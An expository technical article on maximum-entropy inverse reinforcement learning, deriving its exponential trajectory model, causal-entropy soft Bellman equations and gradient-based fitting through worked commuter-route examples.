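# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning: the formulation, its inner loop, its features and its treatment of imperfect demonstrations

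## Inferring a reward from observed behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they do. The answer is a reward function, a rule that scores states of the world or the actions taken in them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MaxEnt IRL) is a family of methods for the inverse problem. It assumes that people are exponentially more likely to choose better courses of action, but sometimes choose worse ones. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes one version of it as the most popular formulation of the inverse problem.

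The problem of inferring a reward from observed behaviour is older than the name "inverse reinforcement learning". *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) traces it to Rudolf Kálmán, who worked on it in 1964 as "inverse optimal control", and to economists who later called it structural estimation. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives three examples of people who face the problem: a labour economist watching workers choose between job offers, a health economist trying to quantify the risks that physicians accept for their patients, and an engineer with recordings of expert helicopter pilots. Each has a log of situations and choices that does not include the reward.

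### A driving route as a decision process

Take a commuter driving from home to work. The standard model of such a problem is a Markov decision process, which has five parts.

The states are the situations the driver can be in. On a road map, each road segment is a state. The actions are the choices open to the driver in a state, here the turns at the end of the segment. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. Transitions on a road map are deterministic, since a left turn always puts the car on the left-hand road, but a helicopter in gusty air can end up in different states after the same action. The reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to each action in each state. For driving, this number is usually negative and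 reflects the time, fuel or stress involved.

The fifth part specifies how rewards add up over time. It can be a horizon, which is a set number of steps after which the process stops, or a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. Route models often don't need discounting because they treat the destination as an absorbing state, where the car stays once it arrives and receives zero reward from then on.

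Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced the method in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and built a model of this kind for the roads around Pittsburgh, with over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 transitions between them. Each destination gives a slightly different decision process, but they assumed that drivers weigh time, safety and fuel in the same way wherever they are going, so trips to different places can all be used to infer one reward.

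A policy $\pi$ is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions, such as one morning's drive. The value of a policy is the total reward it collects on average:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

Reinforcement learning takes the reward and looks for the policy with the highest value. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the reverse problem of extracting the reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". It treated both the easy case, in which the learner knows the expert's whole policy, and the realistic one, in which the learner has only a finite set of recorded trajectories. Assuming that behaviour is optimal means assuming, for example, that a commuter always takes the best available route, which no real commuter does. Much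 of the later work relaxes this assumption.

### Why look for a reward at all

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrated action in each state. This is easier than inferring a reward, because the learner does not have to work out what the driver wants.

One reason to infer a reward is that people find it hard to write one down, even for things they do well. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) describe a highway driver trading off following distance, pedestrians, the kerb, a reasonable speed and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. They wrote that they could drive but did not believe they could state the weights. Engineers they had talked to tended to adjust a reward by hand until the behaviour looked right. However, this is an argument for learning from demonstrations in general, which behavioural cloning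 also does without inferring a reward.

The argument for learning a reward in particular is that it can guide behaviour in situations the demonstrations don't cover. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, imagine a robot that must cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's example routes. A robot that copies the expert learns to turn right at a particular junction, but has no guidance at junctions the expert never visited. A robot that has learned a preference for high speed limits and few stop signs can plan a route through streets it has never seen. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that even a small change in how the environment responds to actions can make a learned policy useless, while the reward behind it may still be valid.

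Rewards also take less space to store than policies, which mattered to the Google Maps researchers. A table of rewards needs one entry for each action in each state, and it serves every destination. A table of policies needs a separate set of entries for each destination, because the right turn depends on where the driver is going. With Pittsburgh's numbers, the reward table has 900,000 entries and the policy table has roughly 270 billion. Nobody would store the policy as a raw table, but Barnes and colleagues also point out that rewards make it easier to serve routes. They can score every road once, store the scores and run an ordinary fast route search for each request, whereas a learned policy has to run again at every step of every trip.

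Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, doubts that the inverse approach makes obvious sense in finance, where costs and rewards are grounded in real things and a designer can measure them. The case for inferring a reward also does not establish that a learned reward will generalise better than a good copy of the observed behaviour, which is a disputed empirical question.

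### Features, and what it takes to match the demonstrator

A reward with a separate free number for each road segment would be hopeless to learn from a few thousand trips. Most of the classic methods therefore describe each state or action by a short list of measured properties, its features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_k$, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$R(s,a) = \theta_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + \theta_k\phi_k(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a)$$

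The learner is given the features and has to find the weights $\theta$. The Pittsburgh model had 22 features: miles driven on roads of each type, speed class and number of lanes, and counts of each kind of turn.

Suppose the commuter has three routes, and the reward depends on two features, travel time and the number of turns across oncoming traffic. Route A takes 20 minutes and has four such turns. Route B takes 25 minutes and has two. Route C, the ring road, takes 30 minutes and has none. If the reward is −1 for each minute and −2 for each turn, the totals are −28, −29 and −30, and the commuter should take A.

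The feature expectation of a policy, written $\mu(\pi)$, is the average total of each feature when the driver follows that policy:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

A learner estimates the demonstrator's feature expectation, $\mu_E$, by averaging the features of the recorded trips. A commuter who takes A on half the mornings and C on the other half has a feature expectation of 25 minutes and 2 turns.

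Abbeel and Ng saw that this average is all a learner needs in order to do as well as the demonstrator. Let $\theta^*$ stand for the driver's true weights, which the learner never sees. Because the reward is linear, the weights come out of the sum, and the comparison takes two lines:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \theta^* \cdot \phi(s_t,a_t)\right] = \theta^* \cdot \mu(\pi)$$

$$|V(\pi) - V(\pi_E)| = |\theta^* \cdot (\mu(\pi) - \mu_E)| \le \|\theta^*\|\,\|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\|$$

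If the two feature expectations are equal, the right-hand side is zero whatever $\theta^*$ is. If they differ by at most $\epsilon$, and $\theta^*$ has length at most 1 (a convention that fixes the scale of the reward), then the learner's true reward is within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's. This bound holds even if the learner's estimate of $\theta^*$ is badly wrong.

Matching is also necessary, as Ziebart and colleagues note. If the learner's averages differ from the demonstrator's in some direction, a driver whose weights point in that direction would score the two policies differently, and the learner cannot rule out that the demonstrator is such a driver.

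The guarantee depends on how well the features capture the true reward. If they leave something out, such as the driver's dislike of passing a particular school, two policies can match on minutes and turns and still differ in something the driver cares about. Abbeel and Ng show that the loss grows in proportion to the largest error that the linear approximation makes in any state, so the guarantee remains useful when omissions are small but not when they are large. The learner is also only guaranteed to match the demonstrator's performance, so a learner that matches a poor driver will drive poorly too.

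It also needs enough demonstrations to estimate the averages. Abbeel and Ng prove that $m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$ trajectories suffice for the guarantee to hold with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 22 features, a shortfall of at most a tenth of the largest possible total reward, and 95% confidence, the bound is about 30,000 trajectories. This is a worst-case bound, and their own experiments used far less data. In a highway simulation with 15 features, one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm learned a policy in recognisably the same style each time. In the car-hitting style, the collision feature averaged 0.117 for the human and 0.133 for the learned policy.

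### Many rewards fit, and so do many policies

Now suppose the commuter's record shows route A every morning. Below are four candidate sets of weights that might explain this, with what each predicts after roadworks add 12 minutes to A and 3 to B.

| Weight per minute | Weight per turn | Best route before | Best route after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | A | B |
| −1 | −2 | A | C |
| 0 | +1 | A | A |
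| 0 | 0 | any | any |

The first driver is in a hurry. The second is also in a hurry but dislikes turning across traffic. The third doesn't care about time and enjoys the turns. All three take route A every morning until the roadworks start, and then each takes a different route. The last row shows a degenerate case that recurs throughout the literature. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour.

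This is no accident of a small example. Jordan Alexander, in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), sets out the condition that Ng and Russell derived for a finite decision process with rewards on states. Relabel the actions so that the expert's choice in every state is $a_1$, write $P_a$ for the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, and put the rewards of all states in a vector $R$. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

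$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0$$

The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ is the long-run value of each state if the expert keeps following the same policy. The factor in front compares where the expert's action leads with where the alternative would have led. The condition holds when no single deviation leads to higher expected value. Setting $R = 0$ satisfies it for any policy. Multiplying a solution by a positive number or adding two solutions gives another solution, so the rewards that fit form a convex cone.

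Some of this freedom is harmless. Arora and Doshi note that rescaling a reward, or adding a constant to it, leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so they prefer to judge a learned reward by how well the behaviour it produces scores under the true reward, rather than by how close its values are to the true ones. Adding a constant can still matter on a road map. If trips end on arrival, an extra penalty on every road segment favours routes with fewer segments. The differences in the table are of another kind, because rescaling a reward cannot change a dislike of turns into a liking for them.

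In one of the five driving styles in Abbeel and Ng's simulation, the human stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars. The weights behind the learned policy were +0.81 for the middle lane, which is sensible, but −0.28 for the left lane and −0.51 for the right, even though the human had never entered either and had expressed no preference between them. The learned policy still spent all its time in the middle lane, as it should, and Abbeel and Ng say their theory guarantees nothing about the weights. But anyone who treated the weights as the driver's preferences and used them on a road with the middle lane closed would be relying on an artefact.

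This weakens the case for learning rewards. The matching guarantee compares two policies in the same environment, where the wrong reward weights do no harm. But a learned reward was meant to carry over to a changed environment, and there the rewards that fit the demonstrations can favour different policies.

Ng and Russell responded by adding a preference among the candidates. They looked for the reward that makes the expert's actions beat the next-best ones by the widest margin, with a penalty on large rewards to keep the answer simple. This excludes the zero reward, at least while the penalty is mild, but they offered it as a heuristic, and nothing about the commuter suggests that true preferences have wide margins. More recent work, such as *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), studies how to estimate the entire set of compatible rewards and leaves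 the selection for later, although planning a route still requires selecting one.

The second ambiguity is that different policies can have the same feature averages. It would remain even if the goal were only to match features, not to recover the reward. The commuter who alternates between A and C averages 25 minutes and 2 turns. A policy that takes B every morning has the same averages, and so does any mix that uses A and C equally often, such as an equal split among all three routes.

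If this commuter's true costs are 1 per minute and 1 per turn, then A is the best route and the trips on C are mistakes. A planner given those weights would return "always A", which misses the commuter's averages by five minutes and two turns. Abbeel and Ng handle such cases by mixing policies, choosing one at random at the start of each trip. The mixture's averages are the policies' own averages weighted by how often each is chosen, so some set of probabilities will match the commuter's. Ziebart and colleagues object that when the demonstrator is imperfect, many different mixtures will match, and the earlier work has no way to choose between them.

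Someone who only wants to drive as well as the commuter can use any of the matching policies, since they all earn the same reward if the reward is linear in minutes and turns. For prediction, the choice of policy matters a great deal. "Always B" matches the recorded feature averages exactly, but it predicts that the commuter will take a road every morning that they never used in the record. Forecasting tomorrow's trip requires choosing one distribution over the three routes, and the feature averages alone give no reason to prefer one matching distribution over another.

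## The maximum-entropy formulation

Ziebart and colleagues settle the choice by taking the most random distribution that still matches the demonstrator's feature averages. Their measure of randomness is entropy. For a distribution $P$ over paths $\zeta$ (complete courses of action, such as whole routes), it is

$$H(P) = -\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta)$$

The quantity $-\log P(\zeta)$ measures how surprising the path $\zeta$ is. It is zero for a path certain to happen and grows without limit as the path's probability falls towards zero. Entropy is the average surprise. Over $n$ possible paths, it ranges from zero, when one path is certain, to $\log n$, when all are equally likely.

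For the commuter who alternates between routes A and C, any distribution with the right averages gives A and C the same probability $p$ and leaves $1-2p$ for B. "Always B" has entropy 0. The commuter's actual habit, half A and half C, has entropy 0.69. An equal split among the three routes has entropy 1.10, the highest of any of these distributions, so a maximum-entropy learner would assign each route probability $1/3$.

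### Why choose the most random distribution

In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed the principle that someone who knows only certain averages of a distribution should choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the averages. Any other choice would favour some paths without justification from the known averages.

That is an appeal to intuition, and statisticians and philosophers have long argued about it. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, develop a more concrete argument, which they trace back at least to 1979. It uses a game in which a forecaster announces a probability for each route, and an opponent then picks the commuter's true habits, using any distribution that has the right averages. When the commuter takes a route, the forecaster receives a penalty of $-\log q$, where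 $q$ is the probability they gave that route. This penalty, the log loss, is small for a route the forecaster thought likely and large for one they thought nearly impossible. The maximum-entropy forecast has the smallest worst-case expected loss.

In the commuter's case, a forecast of one third each has a loss of $\log 3 = 1.10$ whatever the opponent does. A forecast of "always B" has zero loss if the commuter always takes B, but infinite loss on the first morning they take A. A forecast of half A and half C has infinite loss on the first morning they take B.

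How well this argument justifies maximising entropy depends on whether log loss and the worst case are the right standards. The worst case may not suit commuters, who don't choose their routes to make forecasts fail. Grünwald and Dawid don't take a side. They warn that worst-case reasoning has its own problems and that maximising entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence. They also show that other ways of scoring forecasts lead to other definitions of entropy. A navigation company, for example, might score a forecast by how many miles of the route it predicted correctly instead of by log loss.

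A simpler objection is that the forecast gives B a probability of one in three even though the commuter has never taken B. That fact is in the record, but it is lost in the average minutes and turns, which are all the principle uses. Adding a feature that counts trips along B's road would fix this. In "no preference beyond the data", "the data" therefore means only the averages of the chosen features.

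### From matched averages to exponential probabilities

Write $f(\zeta)$ for the feature totals of a path and $\mu_E$ for the demonstrator's averages, and assume for now that every action has a certain outcome, as on a road map. The learner has to solve

$$\max_P\; -\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_\zeta P(\zeta) f(\zeta) = \mu_E, \quad \sum_\zeta P(\zeta) = 1$$

Lagrange's method replaces each constraint with a term that has its own multiplier. Attach a multiplier $\theta_k$ to each feature and a multiplier $\lambda$ to the requirement that probabilities sum to 1:

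$$\Lambda = -\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta) + \theta\cdot\Big(\sum_\zeta P(\zeta) f(\zeta) - \mu_E\Big) + \lambda\Big(\sum_\zeta P(\zeta) - 1\Big)$$

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each path's probability is zero:

$$-\log P(\zeta) - 1 + \theta\cdot f(\zeta) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $P(\zeta)$ gives $\exp(\theta\cdot f(\zeta))$ times a constant that is the same for every path. The constant has to make the probabilities sum to 1, so

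$$P(\zeta) = \frac{\exp(\theta\cdot f(\zeta))}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\zeta'} \exp(\theta\cdot f(\zeta'))$$

Entropy is concave and the constraints are linear, so this stationary point is the maximum. $Z$ is the partition function, a sum over every path the driver could have taken.

The multipliers are reward weights, although the derivation did not mention the demonstrator's preferences, because $\theta\cdot f(\zeta)$ is the total reward of a path when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Paths with equal rewards get equal probabilities, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by $e$. A multiplier also measures how tightly its constraint binds. A feature gets a weight of zero if the most random behaviour that matches the demonstrator's other feature averages would also match the average for that feature.

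The exponential form also explains why the forecaster's loss was the same against every opponent. The log loss on path $\zeta$ is $\log Z - \theta\cdot f(\zeta)$, so its average depends only on the average features, which all the candidate distributions share. Any other forecast does worse if the opponent picks the maximum-entropy distribution, because average log loss is lowest when the forecast matches the true distribution.

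Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning produces one vector of weights and one distribution over trajectories. Gammelli and colleagues introduce the method in their textbook as a search for a distribution over reward functions, but the equations that follow maximise the entropy of trajectories. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, a separate family of methods, does produce a distribution over rewards.

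### The same weights from maximum likelihood

Someone who had never heard of Jaynes could reach the same weights by assuming that drivers follow the exponential formula and looking for the $\theta$ that makes the recorded trips most probable. The average log-probability of the trips is

$$L(\theta) = \theta\cdot\mu_E - \log Z(\theta)$$

The derivative of $\log Z$ is the model's own average of the features, which gives

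$$\nabla L(\theta) = \mu_E - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta\mid\theta)\, f(\zeta)$$

This is the demonstrated features minus the expected features. It is zero exactly when the two match, which is the constraint in the entropy problem. The two problems therefore have the same solution, and the guarantee that a matching policy earns as much reward as the demonstrator still holds.

The gradient also gives a learning rule, which lowers the weight on awkward turns if the recorded drivers make fewer of them than the current weights predict and raises it if they make more. Computing the expected features is the hard part, since it amounts to solving a planning problem at every gradient step.

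When the record is finite, maximising the likelihood can make the weights grow without limit. This happens if a commuter takes route A every morning, because the model's probability of A can approach 1 but never reach it. Ziebart and colleagues point to a remedy from Dudík and Schapire, which lets the model's feature averages miss the observed ones by a bounded margin, since the observed ones are only estimates. This is equivalent to maximising the likelihood with a penalty on the absolute size of each weight, which keeps the weights finite. The penalty is larger for features whose averages are less certain.

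### Three routes in numbers

Maximising entropy picks out one distribution over routes A, B and C, but not one reward. Each step from A to B to C removes two turns and adds five minutes, so weights of $(-1, -2.5)$ per minute and per turn make all three routes equally good and give the equal split. So do $(0, 0)$ and even $(+1, +2.5)$, which describes someone who enjoys both spending time in the car and turning across traffic.

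A second commuter has three routes that do separate the weights.

| Route | Minutes | Awkward turns | Share of trips | Reward under the fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 10 | 0 | 50% | −8.05 |
| Shortcut | 8 | 1 | 40% | −8.27 |
| Riverside road | 12 | 0 | 10% | −9.66 |

The averages are 9.4 minutes and 0.4 turns. $Z$ cancels in ratios of route probabilities, so the weights can be computed by hand. The main road differs from the riverside road only in being two minutes faster, and the commuter takes it five times as often, so $\exp(-2\theta_{\text{min}}) = 5$ and $\theta_{\text{min}} = -0.805$. The shortcut is two minutes faster than the main road, which alone would make it five times as popular. It is only 0.8 times as popular, so the turn must multiply its probability by $0.8/5 = 0.16$, and $\theta_{\text{turn}} = \log 0.16 = -1.833$. An awkward turn therefore lowers a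 route's probability as much as $1.833/0.805 = 2.28$ extra minutes would.

Gradient ascent reaches the same solution less directly. With both weights at zero, the model predicts an equal split across the routes, with averages of 10 minutes and 0.33 turns. The gradient is −0.6 for minutes and +0.07 for turns, so the first step gives turns a small positive weight. As the weight on minutes falls, the model starts to overpredict the shortcut. At weights of −0.805 per minute and 0 per turn, it would send 81% of trips down the shortcut. The gradient for turns is then −0.41, which pushes the turn weight down.

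With three routes and two features, every set of nonzero percentages has a pair of weights that reproduces it exactly, so the perfect fit is not evidence that people's choices follow the exponential model. Predicting choices under changed conditions does test the model. If roadworks add three minutes to the main road, the fitted weights imply that its share will fall from 50% to 8%, while the shortcut's will rise to 73% and the riverside road's to 18%.

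### The case for the method

Suppose a learner assumed that all of the second commuter's trips were optimal. The main road and the riverside road can both be optimal only if the reward does not penalize minutes. In that case, the shortcut can be optimal only if the reward does not penalize turns either. Only the degenerate zero reward fits the whole record.

Under the exponential model, the riverside trips are less likely but still possible, and the learner recovers sensible costs from a record that no useful reward would make optimal. The zero reward also no longer explains every record. It predicts a third of the trips on each route and gives this record an average log-probability of −1.10, against −0.94 for the fitted weights. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that the model gives any set of demonstrations some probability, which matters for human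 data because people often act suboptimally in complex tasks.

The features also fix a single stochastic policy rather than allowing many equally good mixtures, and that policy gives paths with the same reward the same probability. The overall size of the weights now affects the policy too. Doubling both weights leaves the ranking of the routes unchanged but raises the main road's probability to 60% and cuts the riverside road's to 2%. The record therefore determines the scale of the weights, which reflects how consistently the commuter picks the better routes.

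The method does not make the reward unique in general. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives an example in which the reward can take any value for each action in each state. A learner can then set each value to the logarithm of the observed probability of that action in that state, which reproduces the behaviour perfectly whatever the true reward was. A short list of features, rather than entropy maximisation, rules out such answers.

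### Gambling when outcomes are uncertain

On a road map, the driver's choices fully determine the path. In a world with chance, luck also has a say, and the derivation above no longer applies as it stands. Ziebart and colleagues dealt with this in 2008 by imagining that all the luck is drawn in advance, so that each action already has a settled outcome. Within any one draw the world is deterministic and the exponential formula holds, with a $Z$ of its own. Averaging over all possible draws is intractable, so they assumed that chance has little effect on behaviour and that $Z$ is the same in every draw. That leaves

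$$P(\zeta) \approx \frac{\exp(\theta\cdot f(\zeta))}{Z}\prod_t T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t, a_t)$$

which is the earlier formula multiplied by the probability of the transitions along the path.

Suppose an agent can choose a safe action with a reward of 0 or an even bet on +2 or −2, so both options have an expected reward of 0. In the formula, the safe path has weight $e^0 = 1$. The winning path has weight $\tfrac12 e^2 = 3.69$ and the losing path $\tfrac12 e^{-2} = 0.07$, for a total of 3.76. The formula therefore gives the bet a probability of $3.76/4.76$, or 79%.

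The win dominates because the formula exponentiates each outcome's reward before averaging over outcomes. In the resulting distribution over paths, 98% of the bets win, even though a fair coin would win only half of them. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains the error as if the agent could choose a lucky outcome at a "log cost", which for an even chance is only $\log 2 = 0.69$. It also gives a harsher example, simplified from Ziebart's thesis, in which a long safe path leads to a goal worth 1, and a shortcut leads there half the time and to a penalty of −100 the other half. If later rewards are discounted heavily enough, the 2008 formula favours the shortcut, although the safe path always has the higher expected return.

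The even bet also violates the assumption that $Z$ is constant across draws. $Z$ is $1 + e^2 = 8.39$ in the draw where the coin lands well and $1 + e^{-2} = 1.14$ in the draw where it lands badly. Averaging properly over the draws brings the probability of taking the bet back to 50%, but only because the stakes are symmetrical. Even then, 88% of the bets taken would win, because within each draw the driver acts as if they knew how the coin would fall.

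The error affects the inferred preferences as well as the forecasts. Let $\theta$ be the weight on winnings. The formula puts the probability of betting at $\cosh(2\theta)/(1+\cosh(2\theta))$, which is never below one half. If someone takes such bets half the time, the only weight that fits is $\theta = 0$, so the learner would conclude that they don't care about winnings. No weight fits someone who declines more than half the time.

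None of this affects a road map, where transitions are certain. But a textbook by Gammelli and colleagues, dated October 2026, still gives the formula for stochastic environments without calling it an approximation, and its section on the method omits the version that replaced it.

### Causal entropy and the soft Bellman equations

Ziebart's correction, from 2010, changes which randomness the learner maximises. Without discounting, the entropy of a whole trajectory splits into two parts:

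$$H(S, A) = \underbrace{\sum_t H(S_t \mid S_{t-1}, A_{t-1})}_{\text{randomness of the world}} + \underbrace{\sum_t H(A_t \mid S_t)}_{\text{randomness of the agent's choices}}$$

Causal entropy is only the second part. A learner that maximises the total favours actions with noisy results. The even bet adds $\log 2$ to the total, which makes its probability 67% even when the stakes are tiny. "Causal" means that an action can depend on what has already happened but not on what happens later.

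The learner now looks for the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the demonstrator's feature averages. As before, Lagrange multipliers $\theta$ take the place of the matching constraint. For fixed $\theta$, and leaving out a constant, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(\theta\cdot\phi(s_t,a_t) - \log \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

This is an ordinary planning problem with a bonus for randomising, and a planner can solve it backwards from the last step. Suppose that in some state each action $a$ is worth $Q(a)$, counting everything that follows it. The planner picks probabilities $p(a)$ to maximise $\sum_a p(a)(Q(a) - \log p(a))$. Writing $z = \sum_a \exp Q(a)$, this equals

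$$\log z - \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{\exp(Q(a))/z}$$

The subtracted sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $p(a) = \exp(Q(a))/z$. That is therefore the best choice of probabilities, and the state is worth $\log z$. Repeating the argument at each earlier step gives three equations:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a]$$

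$$V(s) = \log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$$

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \exp(Q(s,a) - V(s))$$

These are the soft Bellman equations, which replace the maximum over actions in the standard Bellman equations with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. This logarithm is close to the maximum when one action is far better than the rest and noticeably above it when several are nearly equally good.

Chance now enters only through the expectation in the first line, so the averaging comes before the exponential. For the even bet, $Q = \tfrac12(2) + \tfrac12(-2) = 0$, the same as for the safe action, so the policy bets 50% of the time whatever the weight on winnings. A record of such bets therefore provides no evidence about that weight. This is correct, because a choice between equal expected payoffs cannot show how much someone cares about payoffs. Neither version fits a cautious person who declines nine bets out of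 ten, unless one of the features measures risk.

When transitions are deterministic, the causal version gives the same answer as the path formula. Suppose the second commuter first decides whether to stay on the main road or turn off, and after turning off picks the shortcut or the riverside road. The soft value of turning off is $\log(e^{-8.27} + e^{-9.66}) = -8.05$, which equals the reward of the main road, so half the trips turn off. Of those, 80% take the shortcut, so the main road, shortcut and riverside road again get 50%, 40% and 10% of trips. Valuing the turn-off at its best route alone, −8.27, would put 56% of trips on the main road and make the forecast depend on where the roads branch.

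*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves the general result, with $Z$ equal to $\exp V(s_0)$ for the starting state $s_0$. It also shows that the gradient is still the demonstrated features minus the expected features, and that the link with maximum likelihood still holds. When outcomes are random, however, that link is exact only if the recorded outcomes occur at their true frequencies, and in a finite record they do so only approximately.

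*Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (2021) criticises the justification for causal entropy. It argues that the method restricts the joint distributions it considers before maximising entropy, and it proposes a principle without that restriction. In one scenario in the paper, the two approaches reach the same distribution for different reasons. For a driver, a restriction to behaviour that doesn't depend on knowing the future seems easy to defend, since the alternative is the 2008 formula, which would treat the driver like the clairvoyant gambler.

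### Convexity, and sums that never settle

On a road map, $\log Z$ is convex in the weights, so the likelihood is concave and gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. It can end at any of a range of equally good weights, as it would for routes A, B and C. For settings where outcomes are partly random, Ziebart and colleagues mention a refinement that removes the effect of chance from the demonstrators' averages, but its likelihood is not convex.

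The causal problem is not convex in general when the unknowns are the policy's probabilities, because the chance of reaching a later state depends on products of earlier choice probabilities. Its dual is convex, because it minimizes the planner's best achievable value over $\theta$, and that value is a maximum of functions that are each linear in $\theta$. It also helps to take as the unknown the policy's occupation measure, which records how often the policy visits each pair of state and action, because feature averages are linear in those frequencies. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) uses this form to obtain a convex dual in a setting with large populations of interacting agents. These guarantees require a reward that is linear in its weights, so they are lost when the reward is a neural network.

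$Z$ can also be infinite in problems such as route planning, where a trip can last indefinitely and rewards stop only on arrival. Ziebart and colleagues warn that this can happen even if every reward along the way is negative, because the number of paths can grow with length faster than their weights shrink. With a finite horizon or discounted rewards, $Z$ always converges.

Suppose the second commuter can circle the block before setting off, and each lap takes half a minute. Each lap multiplies a path's weight by $\exp(-0.40) = 0.67$. Each lap can also go in either direction, so there are $2^n$ paths with $n$ laps. Their total weight is proportional to $1.34^n$, and the sum over $n$ is infinite. If a lap takes a full minute, the total is proportional to $0.89^n$ and the sum converges, but the model then predicts an average of more than eight laps each morning.

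A learner that had these laps among its paths would penalise driving more heavily, because the commuter never makes them. More generally, Ziebart and colleagues state that if every demonstration ends after finitely many steps, the best-fitting weights give a finite $Z$. An optimiser can still try weights that give an infinite $Z$ before it reaches the best-fitting ones. In their experiments, they considered only a smaller class of reasonably good paths, which sped up learning and limited the cycles.

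### The economists' version

Economists had reached nearly the same equations earlier, with a different account of why people's choices vary. Rawat and Rust describe causal-entropy learning as "nearly isomorphic" to dynamic discrete choice, a family of models for inferring preferences from sequences of decisions. In 1987, Rust published the key extension of Daniel McFadden's 1973 work from single choices to sequences.

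In these models, a person always takes the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$, and so never randomises or makes mistakes. The term $\varepsilon(a)$ is an extra reward that the person can see and the researcher cannot, such as an errand on the way or a traffic report on the radio. If these hidden rewards are independent from one occasion to the next and follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, then the researcher sees choice probabilities of exactly $\exp(Q - V)$, with the same soft Bellman equations for $Q$ and $V$. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that both assumptions are restrictive and are attractive mainly because they simplify computation. Normally distributed hidden rewards, for instance, give no such simple formula.

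The two accounts fit any record equally well but differ on what the randomness is. In the machine-learning version, the entropy term acts as a preference for mixing one's actions, and Rawat and Rust doubt that people have any reason to care about the entropy of their own policy. In the economic version, the same term is the average hidden reward that people collect by choosing well on each occasion.

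This changes the advice one should give the second commuter. Their average reward from minutes and turns is −8.30, and taking only the main road would give −8.05. If the other trips are mistakes, persuading the commuter to take the main road every day would save the equivalent of 19 seconds a trip. If they had good reasons for those trips, −8.05 should be compared with the soft value of −7.35, which includes the hidden rewards. The same advice would then leave them worse off by the equivalent of 52 seconds a trip. One cannot tell from the record of routes which account is right.

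## Why every update requires solving a planning problem

Whichever account of the randomness is right, the learner fits the weights by following the same gradient, the demonstrated features minus the expected features. The demonstrated features come from the record and stay fixed, but the expected features are the averages that a driver with the current weights would produce, so they have to be recalculated every time the learner adjusts a weight.

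For the second commuter, the gradient at zero weights was −0.6 for minutes and +0.067 for turns. The sign for turns is wrong, since the fitted weight is −1.833. It is positive because the commuter takes the shortcut on 40% of trips, more than the third that the model predicts. While time has no weight, the extra shortcut trips look like a preference for turns.

The table follows gradient ascent from there, with each step moving the weights by 0.2 times the gradient.

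| Steps taken | Weight per minute | Weight per turn | Predicted shares (main, shortcut, riverside) | Gradient for minutes | Gradient for turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | −0.600 | +0.067 |
| 1 | −0.120 | +0.013 | 33%, 42%, 26% | −0.274 | −0.019 |
| 2 | −0.175 | +0.010 | 32%, 46%, 22% | −0.137 | −0.056 |
| 3 | −0.202 | −0.002 | 32%, 47%, 21% | −0.077 | −0.073 |

Recalculating the gradient once reverses its sign for the turn weight, but the weight needs several hundred more steps of this size to get close to −1.833. A learner that kept reusing the first gradient would raise the weight forever.

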